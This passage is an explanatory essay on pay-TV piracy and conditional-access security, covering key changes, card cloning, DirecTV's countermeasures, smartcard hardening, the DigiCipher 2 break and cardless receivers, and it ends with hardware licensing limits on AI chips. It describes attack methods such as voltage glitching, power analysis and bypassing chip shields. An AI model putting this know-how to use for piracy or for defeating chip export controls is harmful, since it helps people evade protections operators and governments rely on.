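An operator can update a receiver's software remotely, but not its circuits. NC+ was still offering vulnerable models in 2018. It told the researchers that it was replacing receivers to improve security, as its agreements with the owners of films and channels required, but that the technical details were confidential. The replacement was not compulsory, and the researchers asked why NC+ was charging subscribers for it. Some subscribers owned their receivers, so NC+ could not simply recall them.

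The researchers considered whether NC+ could get around the 2018 flaw by changing pairing keys faster than a pirate could extract them. Extraction took about eight minutes on average, and they had seen one pairing key stay the same from June to December 2018. Each key change requires a separate message of at least 128 bytes for every paired receiver. For a million subscribers, the operator would have to send 128 megabytes every eight minutes, or a little over two megabits per second, all day. An operator could find that much capacity, but a faster attack would require more. Changing keys faster would also not help with the 2012 flaws, which exposed the control words directly, whatever the pairing key was.

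The other option is to stop supplying vulnerable receivers with premium channels. Microsoft faced a similar choice because the NC+ receivers also used PlayReady, its system for protecting films on demand. Microsoft can revoke a device's certificate, after which film services normally stop issuing licences to that device. The researchers wrote to Microsoft in 2019 and got answers in November 2022, which Security Explorations reproduces in full.

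Microsoft agreed that the certificate used by the ITI-2851S was compromised but had decided not to revoke it immediately. It said it almost never revoked a certificate immediately unless there was a lot of real-world piracy or strong pressure from the owners of the films. It preferred to wait until the manufacturer had fixed the problem and enough people had installed the fix, and then revoke the old certificate. If the manufacturer had followed Microsoft's rules and pirates weren't using the flaw, Microsoft would not insist on a fix. Even after a revocation, each film service could choose to keep supplying films to the device.

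Microsoft said it knew of no widespread piracy from the compromise. This is mildly reassuring, although pirates in Poland had easier options, including tapping the cards in unpaired receivers that got the same broadcast. It also explains Microsoft's caution, since revoking the certificate would have taken films away from every honest owner of an ITI-2851S to stop pirates who, as far as Microsoft knew, were not using it.

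## Changing keys often, and what that can and cannot achieve

Replacing a stolen key helps only if the operator can do it faster than a pirate can get the new one. For NC+'s pairing keys, that would have meant sending every receiver a new key every eight minutes. Operators change some keys much more often than that and never change others, mainly because the number of separate messages required differs from key to key.

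The table assumes 10 million receivers, 64-bit control words and 128-bit service and pairing keys. It leaves out addresses, signatures and repeats.

| Key | Usual lifetime | Who shares it | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control word | 2 to 10 seconds | Everyone watching the channel | One 64-bit key, broadcast to all |
| Service key | Days to months | All authorised cards | 1.28 gigabits, if each card gets its own encrypted copy |
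| Pairing key | Set at activation, sometimes renewed | One card and its receiver | 2.56 gigabits, for two copies per household |
| Root key | The life of the chip | One chip, and anyone with the chip maker's list | 10 million new receivers |

### Why everyone gets the same control word

Sending each of an operator's 10 million receivers a separately encrypted copy of the 64-bit control word every ten seconds would take 10,000,000 × 64 ÷ 10 bits per second, or 64 megabits per second, for a single channel. A typical satellite transponder, which relays a whole group of channels, has less capacity than that.

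A shared message takes up almost no bandwidth by comparison. *Conditional Access System for Digital TV* (Pellerin, 1992) describes Eurocrypt, a European system in which the station repeats the ECM every half second so that viewers don't have to wait when they change channel. Each ECM contains the current control word and the next one. With 64-bit control words, the keys take up 256 bits per second, however many people are watching.

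The French broadcaster Canal+ used one control word for a whole month in its first system, Discret 1, according to Guillou and Giachetti's *Encipherment and Conditional Access* (1994). Each subscriber received a personal code by post and typed it into the decoder, which used its own key to turn the code into the control word. The control word had only 16 bits, so a pirate had to try at most 65,536 possibilities and could use the answer until the end of the month. Guillou and Giachetti call this the major cause of piracy against Discret 1.

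Eurocrypt's control words had 60 bits and lasted about ten seconds. The extra length was enough to prevent guessing. Pellerin calculated that trying one control word per picture frame would take about a billion years. The short lifetime was instead meant to stop subscribers passing control words to their neighbours.

### What it costs to change a service key

Sending 10 million cards a 128-bit service key once a month averages about 500 bits per second. More frequent changes cost proportionally more:

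| New service key | Average capacity needed |
|---|---|
| Every month | 500 bits per second |
| Every day | 15 kilobits per second |
| Every hour | 356 kilobits per second |
| Every minute | 21 megabits per second |

The bandwidth needed in practice is higher, mostly because the operator can't tell which receivers are switched on. In the EBU's model system, each new message goes out as soon as possible and then joins a queue that repeats until the message expires, which might be a month later for a message granting rights. For a household returning from holiday to get its key within an hour of switching on, the operator has to send all 10 million messages every hour. That takes 356 kilobits per second even if the key changes only once a month.

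Operators can save capacity by addressing cards in groups. Eurocrypt could use the capacity of one mono sound channel to send rights to about 250 individual customers a second, so reaching 10 million would have taken 11 hours. With cards in groups of 256, it could reach a million customers in 20 seconds. The operator broadcast the new right once for everyone, and each group's message included one bit per card to show whether that card should accept it.

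But the cards in a group also have to share a key, as Guillou and Giachetti point out. A pirate who opens one card can then read every message to its group. To shut him out, the operator has to stop using the group's key and send messages to the other 255 cards individually.

Changing keys often is practical when there are few receivers. EBU's *BISS2* (2018) is an open standard for protecting professional feeds, such as a sports event on its way to broadcasters. The sender encrypts the equivalent of a service key separately for each receiver, using that receiver's 2,048-bit public key. Sending 100 receivers a new key every minute would take about 3.4 kilobits per second. The sender can therefore replace the key during a live event and withhold the new one from any receiver it no longer wants to serve, without interrupting the others, according to EBU's *BISS-CA Conditional Access Mode for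 BISS2*.

### Cutting off people who stop paying

Changing the service key also cuts off subscribers who blocked the message that would have switched off their cards. A card that misses the new key stops working, so blocking messages only harms the person doing it. The operator doesn't send the new key to people who have cancelled.

A pay-TV operator can't send every remaining subscriber a new key each time someone cancels. In 2006 the journalist Chris Forrester reported in TVBEurope that EchoStar, Dish Network's parent company, had 12.04 million subscribers and was losing about 1.64% of them a month. That is one cancellation every 13 seconds. Sending all the remaining subscribers a new 128-bit key each time would have required about 117 megabits per second of bandwidth.

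According to Guillou and Giachetti, European broadcasters had argued at length about whether having the key should be enough to give a subscriber the right to watch. Some wanted it to be, which meant that withdrawing one person's right required changing everyone's key. Others wanted every card to hold the key, along with personal conditions on when the card could use it. Guillou and Giachetti preferred conditions because the operator could change one subscriber's rights without disturbing the rest.

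Their solution is cheaper, but it relies on the card's software to enforce the conditions, and pirates had reprogrammed cards to ignore them. When someone cancels, an operator can combine the two methods by changing the conditions on their card immediately and leaving it out of the next key change. A subscriber who blocks the message or alters the card then gets free television for the rest of the month at most, unless the card's own key lets them read messages meant for other people.

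### Which pirates a new key stops

A new service key stops pirates who have only the old one. They must then get the new key and pass it on to their customers, many of whom won't know how to install it. Premiere, then Germany's largest pay-TV company, estimated that more than 90% of the people watching its channels illegally had little or no technical knowledge. When the key changed, these viewers lost the picture and had to go back to the dealer.

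Changing keys more often doesn't help much once pirates automate the updates, as Dish's pirates did with internet key sharing. The Scandinavian broadcaster Canal Digital changed the keys of its Conax system more and more often but still could not keep pirates out.

Changing keys does not stop a pirate who has copied a whole card. Suppose he extracts everything in the Browns' card, including the individual key that decrypts its EMMs. He makes 1,000 clones and keeps paying the Browns' subscription. When the operator sends the Browns a new service key, all 1,000 clones receive the same message from the satellite, decrypt it and keep working. Guillou and Giachetti concluded that changing the key frequently does not improve security against such clones.

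To stop cloned cards from working, the operator has to find out which card the pirate copied and exclude it from the next key change. It can often identify that card by buying a clone and reading its identity. The pirate then needs another genuine card, but if he already knows how to open that model, he can soon sell new clones.

Changing a pairing key is equally useless against a thief who has the receiver's root key.

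### Kuhn's key matrix

If pirates have opened a few cards, the operator wants to send a new key that all the other cards can read and the opened ones cannot. It can send the key to each honest card separately, which takes 1.28 gigabits for 10 million cards. Sending it to groups of cards that share a key takes less data, but a shared key is more useful to a thief. Kuhn's scheme gives each card a different combination of shared keys, so that after pirates have learned some of the keys, an honest card usually still has one they don't know.

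In his small example, the operator has 30 keys in six rows of five. Each card gets one randomly chosen key from each row. For a routine change, the operator encrypts the new service key under the five keys of any one row and broadcasts the five copies. Every card has one of those five keys, so it can read one of the copies. The broadcast takes 640 bits, however many subscribers there are.

Now suppose pirates open two cards and publish the keys. The numbers below show which of the five keys each card has in each row:

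| Row | Opened card A | Opened card B | Browns' card | Greens' card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | **5** | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | **1** | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two opened cards have no key in common, so the pirates have 12 of the 30 keys. The operator encrypts a new service key under each of the other 18 and broadcasts the 18 copies, a total of 2,304 bits. The Browns still have two safe keys, shown in bold, and can read two of the copies. By chance, the pirates have all six of the Greens' keys, so the Greens need a new card because the pirates could read any message their current one could.

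Few households are in the Greens' position. An honest subscriber's card has a two-in-five chance of holding a stolen key in any one row, so the chance that all six of its keys are stolen is (2/5)⁶, or about 0.4%. Of 10 million subscribers, about 41,000 would need new cards, and the rest would recover over the air.

If the opened cards happen to share some keys, the pirates have fewer. Kuhn's general formula allows for this. With L rows of K keys and C opened cards, the average share of honest cards that the operator has to replace is:

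(1 − (1 − 1/K)^C)^L

For the small example, this gives about 0.2%. Kuhn also proposed a larger version with ten rows of 30 keys. Even if pirates opened 20 cards, the operator would have to replace only 0.08% of honest subscribers' cards, or about 8,000 out of 10 million.

The protection weakens quickly as pirates open more cards. By the same formula, 50 opened cards would force the operator to replace 13% of honest subscribers' cards in the larger version, and 100 would force it to replace 71%. The scheme therefore works only while opening a card is slow or expensive, because a pirate with a cheap, repeatable method could easily open 100.

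The operator also has to know which keys the pirates have. It can extract them from clones on sale, which is one reason Kuhn wanted operators to buy pirate devices routinely. It cannot do this if a pirate keeps the keys on his own server and sends customers only control words.

### Why ten seconds is long enough to share a key

Ten seconds is plenty of time to pass on a control word over the internet. Sending a 64-bit control word every ten seconds takes 6.4 bits per second, so even a slow telephone modem could carry the control words for hundreds of channels.

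If the ECM contains both the current and next control words, as in Eurocrypt, and the card decrypts them together, the pirate gets each control word up to ten seconds before his customers need it, so he may not have to send it quickly.

An operator could shorten the interval further, for example to two seconds. The pirate would have less time to deliver each control word, but sending a few bytes over the internet usually takes only a fraction of a second. To seriously hinder him, the operator would probably have to change control words more than once a second, and honest subscribers' cards and receivers would have to handle that rate too.

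Premiere had trouble with much slower key changes. In September 2003 it replaced a broken system with a version of Nagravision that changed its decryption keys (presumably the control words) every 80 seconds. Within weeks, hackers were exploiting the long interval, so Premiere shortened it to less than ten seconds. Paying customers then complained of stuttering pictures and dropouts, and some saw a message that their card was not authorised. The problems lasted for weeks. Premiere blamed three simultaneous faults, including the faster key changes.

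So it was worth going from 80 seconds to ten, but there was little to gain by going much lower.

### Changing the card's code over the air

An operator can also change what the card does with its keys. This is harder for pirates to counter than a new key. A clone that holds the right secrets can decrypt a new key automatically, but when the card's code changes, someone has to work out what the new code does and rewrite the clone's software to match.

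The EBU suggested issuing cards that already stored two algorithms and a date for switching from one to the other. The operator could change the date by broadcast, so if the first algorithm leaked, it could switch early and leave clones using the wrong one. This would work against pirates who had obtained only the algorithm in use, but not against anyone who had read out the card's entire memory, because they would already have both.

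The obscure broadcast commands in BSkyB's series 09 VideoCrypt cards were a more flexible version of frequent key changes. According to Kuhn, many of them added extra rounds to the calculation of the control word, so BSkyB could vary the calculation from one message to the next.

DirecTV carried out the best-documented operation of this kind on its NDS cards. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), it began in the 1990s, when DirecTV broadcast programs that searched its "H" cards for pirate code and damaged the software of any card that contained it. Hackers responded by making their altered cards read-only, so DirecTV could no longer write to them.

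DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to all the H cards and reprogrammed its receivers to reject any card that didn't have them. Genuine cards stored the bytes automatically. The hackers had to add them by hand or make their cards writable again. DirecTV made 63 such updates, the last in November 2000. By then the hackers had realised that the bytes were pieces of a program, which they had been installing on their own cards.

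On Sunday 21 January 2001, DirecTV sent the command that activated the program. According to one hacking site's analysis, the program wrote an endless loop into the card's write-once memory, which permanently disabled the card. Thousands of altered cards stopped working that night.

The attack did not affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a card, according to The Register. A PC doesn't have the card's write-once memory, and its owner can tell it to ignore a command. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that altered versions of DirecTV's next card, the "HU", were already for sale and that dozens of websites were soon offering workarounds. DirecTV started mailing another generation of cards 15 months later.

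Nagravision's supplier also used countermeasures, though it published less detail. *Overview of Worldwide Pay TV Piracy Countermeasures* (Fullton, 2003), a Nagravision product manager's presentation to Hong Kong's legislature, describes the routine. The company watched the market, analysed pirate devices, developed a countermeasure, chose the best time to use it and deployed it "safely". Safe deployment matters because a mistake in code sent to every card could also disable the cards of millions of honest subscribers. Fullton told the legislators that countermeasures were costly and that technology alone was not enough. Hong Kong Cable installed a new digital system in September 2001, and pirate devices for it were in specialist shops 18 months later.

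These countermeasures mostly served to slow piracy until the operator could issue new cards. By 2006, pirates had broken Nagravision cards that EchoStar issued in 2003 or earlier. Kudelski's finance director told reporters that year that the company was putting countermeasures in place and that the newer cards were safe. Dish still replaced its cards again, this time with Nagravision 3.

In 2003, Premiere expected pirates to break the new version of Nagravision within a year, but more than a year later there was still no practical way to watch illegally. By March 2008, Premiere had said that hackers had breached its encryption, according to Advanced Television's *Kudelski sinks on hacks* (2008).

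That August, Premiere began sending NDS's VideoGuard software by satellite to twelve models of receiver already in customers' homes, as Digital TV News' *Premiere* (2008) reported. It updated the receivers in stages and advised customers to switch them on about an hour before the programme they wanted to watch. Because of the download, Premiere did not have to replace those receivers, but it still had to replace the cards.

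## Moving secrets off the removable card

Before the early 1990s, American satellite decoders held their secrets permanently, so a security break meant replacing the whole decoder. Suppliers then moved the secrets to cards, which an operator could replace while keeping the receivers, as Premiere did. They later divided the secrets between the card and the receiver's chip, and eventually sold cardless systems, in which the receiver again holds all the secrets.

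### From VideoCipher II to the replaceable card

General Instrument's VideoCipher II was the standard scrambling system for American satellite television in the 1980s. By 1987 more than 50 programme services had chosen it and hundreds of thousands of decoders were in use, according to the manufacturer's paper *The VideoCipher II Satellite Television Scrambling System* (Medress). Each decoder kept its identity, keys and viewing rights in a built-in chip. Pirates learned to alter that chip, for example by giving it the identity of a paying subscriber's decoder.

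Broadcasters responded by changing the most important keys almost daily instead of monthly. Pirates then sold modems that dialled a computer bulletin board and downloaded the new keys, more than a decade before Dish's pirates did the same over the internet.

In January 1992 General Instrument announced that it would replace the decoders. It planned to give paying customers about 250,000 new ones, at a cost of more than $50 million, or about $200 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Signal Descrambler Aims to Foil Satellite-Dish ‘Pirates’*. Once those customers had switched, the company would change the signal so that the old decoders stopped working. An estimated 600,000 Americans were watching on altered decoders, and the company hoped they would then buy a new one for $399 to $500 and subscribe.

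The new model, VideoCipher RS (for "renewable security"), had a slot for a small card, so that if the system was broken again, the company could send out new cards instead of new decoders. When DirecTV replaced its cards ten years later, it budgeted only a few dollars for each.

The European systems of the 1990s, such as VideoCrypt, went further and kept the secrets in a card from the start. Pairing then gave the receiver's chip a secret of its own. This table compares the four arrangements:

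| Where the secrets are | What a pirate can take from one opened device | What the operator replaces if the design is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the decoder | Everything needed to watch | Every decoder |
| In the card | Everything needed to make clones | Every card |
| Divided between card and receiver chip | From the card, the service key; from the chip, the pairing key and control words | Cards or receivers, depending on which part is broken |
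| In the receiver, with no card | The service key and control words | Software, if the flaw is there; otherwise every receiver |

Ordinary pairing divides the secrets unevenly, because a pirate with the card's service key doesn't need the chip. In 2009 SypherMedia and Cryptography Research, a San Francisco chip-security company, offered a more even division, in which a security circuit called CryptoFirewall inside the receiver's main chip shared decryption with the card. SypherMedia's Dennis Flaharty told Scientific American that if someone reprogrammed the card to open more channels, it would no longer work properly with the circuit and the picture would disappear. A pirate would therefore have to break both parts, and the operator could still replace the card, which was the cheaper of the two.

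### How manufacturers harden a card

In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), Kömmerling and Kuhn described the main ways to attack a smartcard chip: touching its wires with fine needles, cutting into it with lasers or ion beams, measuring its power consumption, or disturbing it while it ran. Pirates had already used many of these methods on pay-TV cards, and the cards of the time offered little protection.

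Manufacturers gradually added sensors that can detect light, an unusual voltage or an abnormal clock speed, and make the chip reset or erase its keys. But a card has no battery, so its sensors don't work while an attacker dissolves the plastic around the unpowered chip.

A shield is a layer of fine wires over the top of the chip. If someone cuts a wire to reach the circuits below, the chip detects the break when it is next switched on and will not run. Shields differ a lot in density. IOActive's *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010) compared two chips made on similar processes. Infineon's shield had 20 circuits arranged in five zones, while STMicroelectronics' had a single wire running back and forth across the chip. An attacker with an ion beam can lay a new wire around the hole he wants to make, so a single wire is easier to bypass than 20 circuits.

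Custom logic replaces part of the card's software with a specially designed circuit. To imitate the card in software, a pirate must first work out what the circuit does so that the software can reproduce it. BSkyB's series 10 VideoCrypt card had a custom chip next to its ordinary processor. Kuhn shows a device in which pirates had disconnected the card's processor and wired their own to the custom chip, which let them use the chip without understanding it. The chip probably still hurt their business, because every device made this way needed a genuine card.

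Power analysis works because a chip's power consumption depends on what it is calculating. TV Technology reports that the 16 rounds of the DES cipher show up clearly in a recording of that consumption. Designers added electrical noise, but attackers removed it by comparing many recordings statistically. Designers also varied the clock speed so that the recordings would not line up, but researchers realigned them with a method from speech recognition, which has to match words spoken at different speeds. A more thorough defence is to mix the key with fresh random numbers during the calculation, so that the power consumption reveals less about the key. Most of the successful attacks came from researchers rather than pirates.

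An attacker can also briefly disturb a chip's power supply or clock to make it garble or skip an instruction, such as the one that checks whether the viewer has paid. To defend against this, designers build chips that generate their own clock signal, monitor their voltage, and do important calculations twice to compare the results.

Very little is public about which of these defences NDS and Nagra used. NDS told investors that it designed its own chips, and Nagra said the same of its cards in its 2016 white paper on cardless systems. Nagra also claimed that some smaller rivals used chips of a type common in banking and telephones, so an attack developed against bank cards might also work on their pay-TV cards. This is a reasonable argument for a custom chip, although independent researchers are less likely to examine a chip that nobody else uses.

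Smart cards in general were still open to attack during the years when VideoGuard went without a clone. In 2008 Chris Tarnovsky, a hacker whom News Corporation had paid for several years, demonstrated smart card hacking to Wired in his San Diego laboratory. Cablefax's *How to Harden CA and Become Less Insecure* treated this demonstration as the leading evidence that smart cards were weak. It makes it hard to believe that nobody could have broken into the chips in the newest NDS or Nagra cards, though it doesn't show that Tarnovsky could have done so himself.

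### Why a receiver chip is harder to open but easier to program

Reading secrets with a microscope and needles is harder on a receiver's main chip than on a card's chip. The main chip is larger and usually made on a finer process, so an attacker has more circuitry to search and smaller wires to probe. Modern packaging also makes the chip harder to expose and reconnect.

But the receiver's chip also runs an operating system, menus, recording software and often internet applications. Any of these may let an attacker run his own program, and the STMicroelectronics flaws showed what such a program could do. A card runs one small program and accepts short messages in a fixed format, so its designers have much less to check.

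A separate security circuit inside the receiver's chip is small and does one job, like a card, but the chip around it is hard to probe. Digital TV News' *Broadcom signs license agreement for CryptoFirewall™ security technology* (2009) described CryptoFirewall as a self-contained circuit that should protect its keys "even if surrounding components are compromised". That protection should have prevented attacks like the one in Poland, provided that the circuit gave the rest of the chip no harmful commands.

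The receiver's chip still could not be replaced. An operator can issue a card with a better chip every few years, but a receiver may stay in use for 15 years while attackers' equipment gets better and cheaper.

### Gerlinsky's study of DigiCipher 2

The best public test of an ageing, non-removable security chip is Chris Gerlinsky's attack on DigiCipher 2, the digital system that General Instrument introduced in the 1990s. It was one of two common systems on North American cable, and one of Canada's two satellite operators also used it. *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, a 2016 hacker conference talk by Gerlinsky, a Canadian who reverse-engineers chips for a living, describes how he broke it. According to the talk's abstract at TIB, a German technical library, the system was used in millions of receivers and had remained secure for more than 15 years.

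DigiCipher 2 does all its decryption in one chip soldered into the receiver, so there is no connection between card and receiver to tap. The system also changes the key that decrypts the picture every 133 milliseconds, or sometimes every second. Sending each key in encrypted form would use a lot of capacity, so the operator broadcasts a counter instead, and the chip calculates the next key by encrypting the counter under a longer-lasting key for that channel. At the faster rate, a pirate sharing the short-lived keys would have to deliver more than seven a second on time.

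Gerlinsky did most of the work over about two years, a few weeks at a time. Used receivers cost him around $20 each. One of his microscopes cost about $10,000 with its camera and other parts, but he thought a $1,000 to $2,000 microscope would have been good enough for such an old chip. He photographed the chip to recover its program, studied the program for weaknesses, and then disturbed the power supply until the chip ran his own code. He used up perhaps half a dozen chips. When he finally tried a chip from a receiver with a live subscription, he got its keys on the first attempt.

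He wrote software that used those keys to decrypt the provider's channels on both cable and satellite. A subscription to one channel was enough, because every authorised receiver got the same provider-wide key. The chip's program controlled which channels the key opened, much as the card's software had in VideoCrypt. Operators were supposed to change this key monthly, but some cable companies had kept the same one for years.

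He was nevertheless impressed by the design. The chip kept its keys in memory that went blank if the battery was disconnected, which ruled out many laboratory attacks. The designers had also placed traps in the middle of the keys, so a program reading straight through the memory would reset the chip before copying a whole key. He noticed no obvious bugs in the software.

The operator could not update the chip's software. Gerlinsky saw this as both a strength and a weakness, because an attacker could not permanently change the chip but the operator could not send it new countermeasures. He also worked out the one variation of the cipher that the designers had built in, which he thought they were saving for use against pirates.

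Their other precaution was a slot for an upgrade card, as in VideoCipher RS. Nobody had broken the system, so the slot stayed empty, and the manufacturer left it out of newer receivers. Some of the newer cable receivers used a different removable module, the CableCARD, and the newer built-in chips may have been stronger than the one Gerlinsky studied. But if someone did break the system, a receiver with neither a slot nor a module could not be fixed cheaply by inserting a new card or module.

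### Why pirates may have left it alone

Gerlinsky, working alone and part-time with modest equipment, broke a system that had survived for over 15 years. The attack had become easier since the late 1990s, when the chip was new and good equipment cost more. But that is only part of the explanation, because the same chip was still in use in about 2005, when pirates were spending far more than Gerlinsky did on attacking other systems.

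Pirates probably had better ways to make money than attacking DigiCipher 2. DirecTV and Dish carried many of the same channels, and pirates already knew how to alter or imitate their cards. Hardware for pirating DigiCipher 2 would also have been hard to supply. The keys inside the chip were hard to change, so pirates could not easily turn cheap used receivers into copies of a subscriber's receiver. The free-to-air receivers that Dish's pirates reprogrammed would not have worked either, since they followed the DVB standard and DigiCipher 2 did not. Even in 2016, few off-the-shelf computer devices could receive DigiCipher 2 satellite signals.

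Breaking DigiCipher 2 may never have offered the large profit that Kuhn assumed when he estimated "within weeks." Someone may also have broken it earlier and kept quiet. Gerlinsky said only that it had remained secure as far as he knew.

The number of years a system lasts is a poor measure of how hard it is to break. DigiCipher 2 outlasted both of BSkyB's first two generations of VideoGuard card, but pirates had much stronger reasons to attack BSkyB, so DigiCipher 2's longer life doesn't show that its 1990s chip was better.

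### Nagra's warning about cardless systems

Cardless systems first became common in internet television over telephone lines, where the network is closed and a server can check each receiver. In the 2010s, suppliers also started offering them for one-way satellite and cable, mainly to save the cost of buying and distributing cards.

In its 2016 paper, Nagra warned operators against most of these products. Nagra sold both cards and its own cardless system, so it had two reasons to criticise its rivals. It argued that most cardless systems relied on software deliberately scrambled to make it hard to understand, and that pirates would eventually work it out. The operator could then broadcast new software, but a system under regular attack might need this every few months, and each download to millions of receivers would take up capacity. Sooner or later, Nagra argued, the pirates would get ahead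 and the operator would have to issue cards after all.

According to Nagra, a broken receiver chip would be worse than a broken card, because the chip unscrambles the picture. New software could not repair the chip and a new card probably would not help, so the operator would have to replace the receivers. Ten million receivers at $25 each, a low estimate from 2012, would cost $250 million, compared with $50 million for ten million cards at $5 each.

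Nagra was right about the cost, but the same thing can happen to a system with cards. The Polish receivers had cards, and the flaws in their chips could not be repaired either. But a card limits the damage, because a pirate who breaks the receiver's chip gets control words to share but not the service key. In a cardless system he may get both, which would let him make clones.

Nagra designed the receiver so that a smart card could take over the unscrambling if the system's security was broken. Nagra said no other supplier offered this. The operator would need a card slot in every receiver and would have to buy the cards if that happened, but it could keep the receivers.

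### The case for leaving out the card

Cryptography Research, which Rambus later owned, argued that cardless systems would eventually be safer than cards. It had an interest in saying so, because operators who gave up cards would need a circuit like CryptoFirewall in the receiver. Its main argument was that in a cardless system the control word never leaves the chip, so a pirate has no connection to tap and must attack the chip. In an article for The Next Platform, Rambus added that pirates had already moved from attacking cards to attacking the connection, and then the receiver's chip. If pirates can get control words from the chip, the card the operator pays for no longer protects much.

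This is a good argument about control word sharing but a weaker one about cloning, because the card still protects the service key. Conax, which supplied card systems, argued that cards protected premium channels better.

Electronic Specifier's *STMicroelectronics Arms Pay-TV Industry in Battle Against Piracy* repeats Cryptography Research's claim that CryptoFirewall was in more than 75 million devices and had an "unblemished" record. A later Electronic Specifier announcement, *MStar Semiconductor selects Cryptography Research for robust security*, raised the number to 100 million. These are a seller's claims, and the device counts don't show how many of the devices worked without a card or how hard anyone had tried to break them.

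Farncombe took a middle position on cardless systems in a 2012 white paper, whose conclusions TV Technology summarises in *Cardless security comes of age for one-way broadcast*. Verimatrix, which sold software-based cardless systems, paid for the paper, so its warnings are more persuasive than its praise. Farncombe thought cardless systems suited one-way broadcasters with few customers or few exclusive programmes. They could also make sense in countries with fast broadband, where pirates could copy and restream the picture whatever system the operator used. Even then, Farncombe recommended a card slot in case someone made a perfect clone.

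Farncombe also advised operators to keep secrets unique to a cardless receiver, such as its root key, in a secure processor. It advised putting the parts that handle keys common to all receivers, and that might need changing, in the main processor, where the operator can update them. This makes software breaks easier to repair, but it puts the shared keys in the part of the receiver that is easier to attack.

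Farncombe surveyed more than 200 people in the industry for the same paper, and 90% saw logistical and cost advantages in cardless systems, according to Advanced Television's *Farncombe* (2012). This explains why operators wanted cardless systems but is not evidence that the systems were secure. TV Technology's *TV Anywhere will need hardware security* reports that Verimatrix itself licensed CryptoFirewall to add to its software, so the company seems to have accepted that premium channels needed some hardware protection.

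By then the two sides disagreed more about whose circuit should replace the card than about the card itself. An undated note from ABI Research, apparently from the early 2010s, named Nagra and Irdeto as the leading suppliers of cardless systems to markets with low subscription prices. In Digital TV Europe's *Securing the future of pay TV*, Nagra promoted its cardless product and called its rivals' software "spaghetti code". Nagra's product decrypts control words in hardware.

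Nagra's view of what counted as secure also changed with its products. In 2016 it criticised systems that ran their software in a protected area of the receiver's processor, saying such areas could not withstand the best hardware attacks. NAGRAVISION's *Cardless Solution*, a later product page, offers a choice between Nagra's dedicated circuit and such an area, and promises "an unparalleled level of protection". In September 2025 the company was again advertising a product that relied less on protected areas, which it said "vary across devices and degrade over time".

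### Cardless systems in 2025 and 2026

Reliable counts of cardless receivers are hard to find. According to the ABI Research note, NDS (by then part of Cisco) had shipped the most, to the American cable company Cablevision. Most broadcasters using cardless systems in 2016 had fewer than 200,000 subscribers, according to Nagra. Some larger operators also adopted them. Rambus' *Smarter than a smartcard* names Dish TV India as one.

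Recent company accounts show that cards are becoming less important, but they don't show that cardless satellite receivers are replacing them. The Kudelski Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that its digital security business serves 450 operators. That business now earns a smaller share of its revenue from cards and other hardware and a larger share from software and services, according to the group's results for the year. Revenue from its older products fell by 12% to $167 million, while sales of watermarking and streaming protection grew by almost 40%.

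Verimatrix (2026) reported a "structural and ongoing decline" in royalties from new set-top boxes. Its non-recurring revenue, which includes those royalties, fell by 42% in 2025, partly because of weak sales in Latin America. If operators were simply exchanging cards for cardless receivers, Verimatrix should have gained. Much of the business seems to be moving to streaming instead, where every viewer has an internet connection and a server can withhold keys from a suspicious device.

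Apart from Gerlinsky's work on DigiCipher 2, few breaks of cardless pay-TV systems are publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that the newer systems are secure, since many of them protect cheap channels, and pirates can restream expensive channels instead of breaking the system.

Suppliers are still trying to make built-in systems renewable. Nagravision's 2025 product, developed with the chip maker MediaTek, protects streamed programmes with a root of trust and a key ladder in the chip. The device can receive its credentials after it has left the factory, according to AVNation's *NAGRAVISION and MediaTek Reinvent Streaming Security with Next-Gen DRM Protection* (2025). An operator should therefore be able to replace stolen credentials remotely, and thieves would gain less by stealing from the factory. But the chip needs a working root of trust to receive new credentials safely, so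 if pirates have broken the root of trust, the owner still needs a new device.

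## What hardware-enforced limits on AI chips would consist of

Companies train and run the largest AI models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. But smugglers can still take chips to those countries after an approved buyer has received them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

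A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function inside an AI chip that verifies or restricts where the chip operates, what it does or who uses it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe two main reasons to want one. It could let exporters and their customers prove cheaply that chips had stayed where the rules allow, and it could let governments that had agreed to limit AI development check each other's compliance without seeing anyone's data or models. They add that reliable checks might let governments relax export controls, though they concede that the confidence needed could be extremely high.

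Most proposals for hardware-enforced limits on AI chips exist only on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposals and rates how close each is to use. The four designs described below each control something different. The example for all four is a hypothetical operator in Singapore that has bought 1,000 chips on condition that they stay there.

### Licences that run out

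With a renewable licence, a chip works only for as long as some authority keeps approving it. The authority has a private key for signing licences, and the manufacturer stores the matching public key permanently in every chip. Each chip also has its own identity number. Renewal works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, N, and outputs it with its identity number.
2. The operator sends both to the authority, with whatever evidence the authority demands.
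3. If the authority is satisfied, it signs a message containing the identity number, N and an allowance of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then adds the allowance to its counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until the next licence arrives.

The identity number prevents the operator from using one chip's licence on another, and N prevents him from reusing an old licence. He can deliver the messages by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why the scheme is usually called offline licensing.

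Nvidia's H100 chip, the focus of much of this research, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a licence for 30 days of continuous work would allow about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. In a version from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so a month-long job would take more than eight years. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee.

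An operator who could restore the counter to an earlier value could use one licence forever, so the chip needs a counter that software can't reset. An attacker could instead disturb the chip's voltage while the chip checks the signature.

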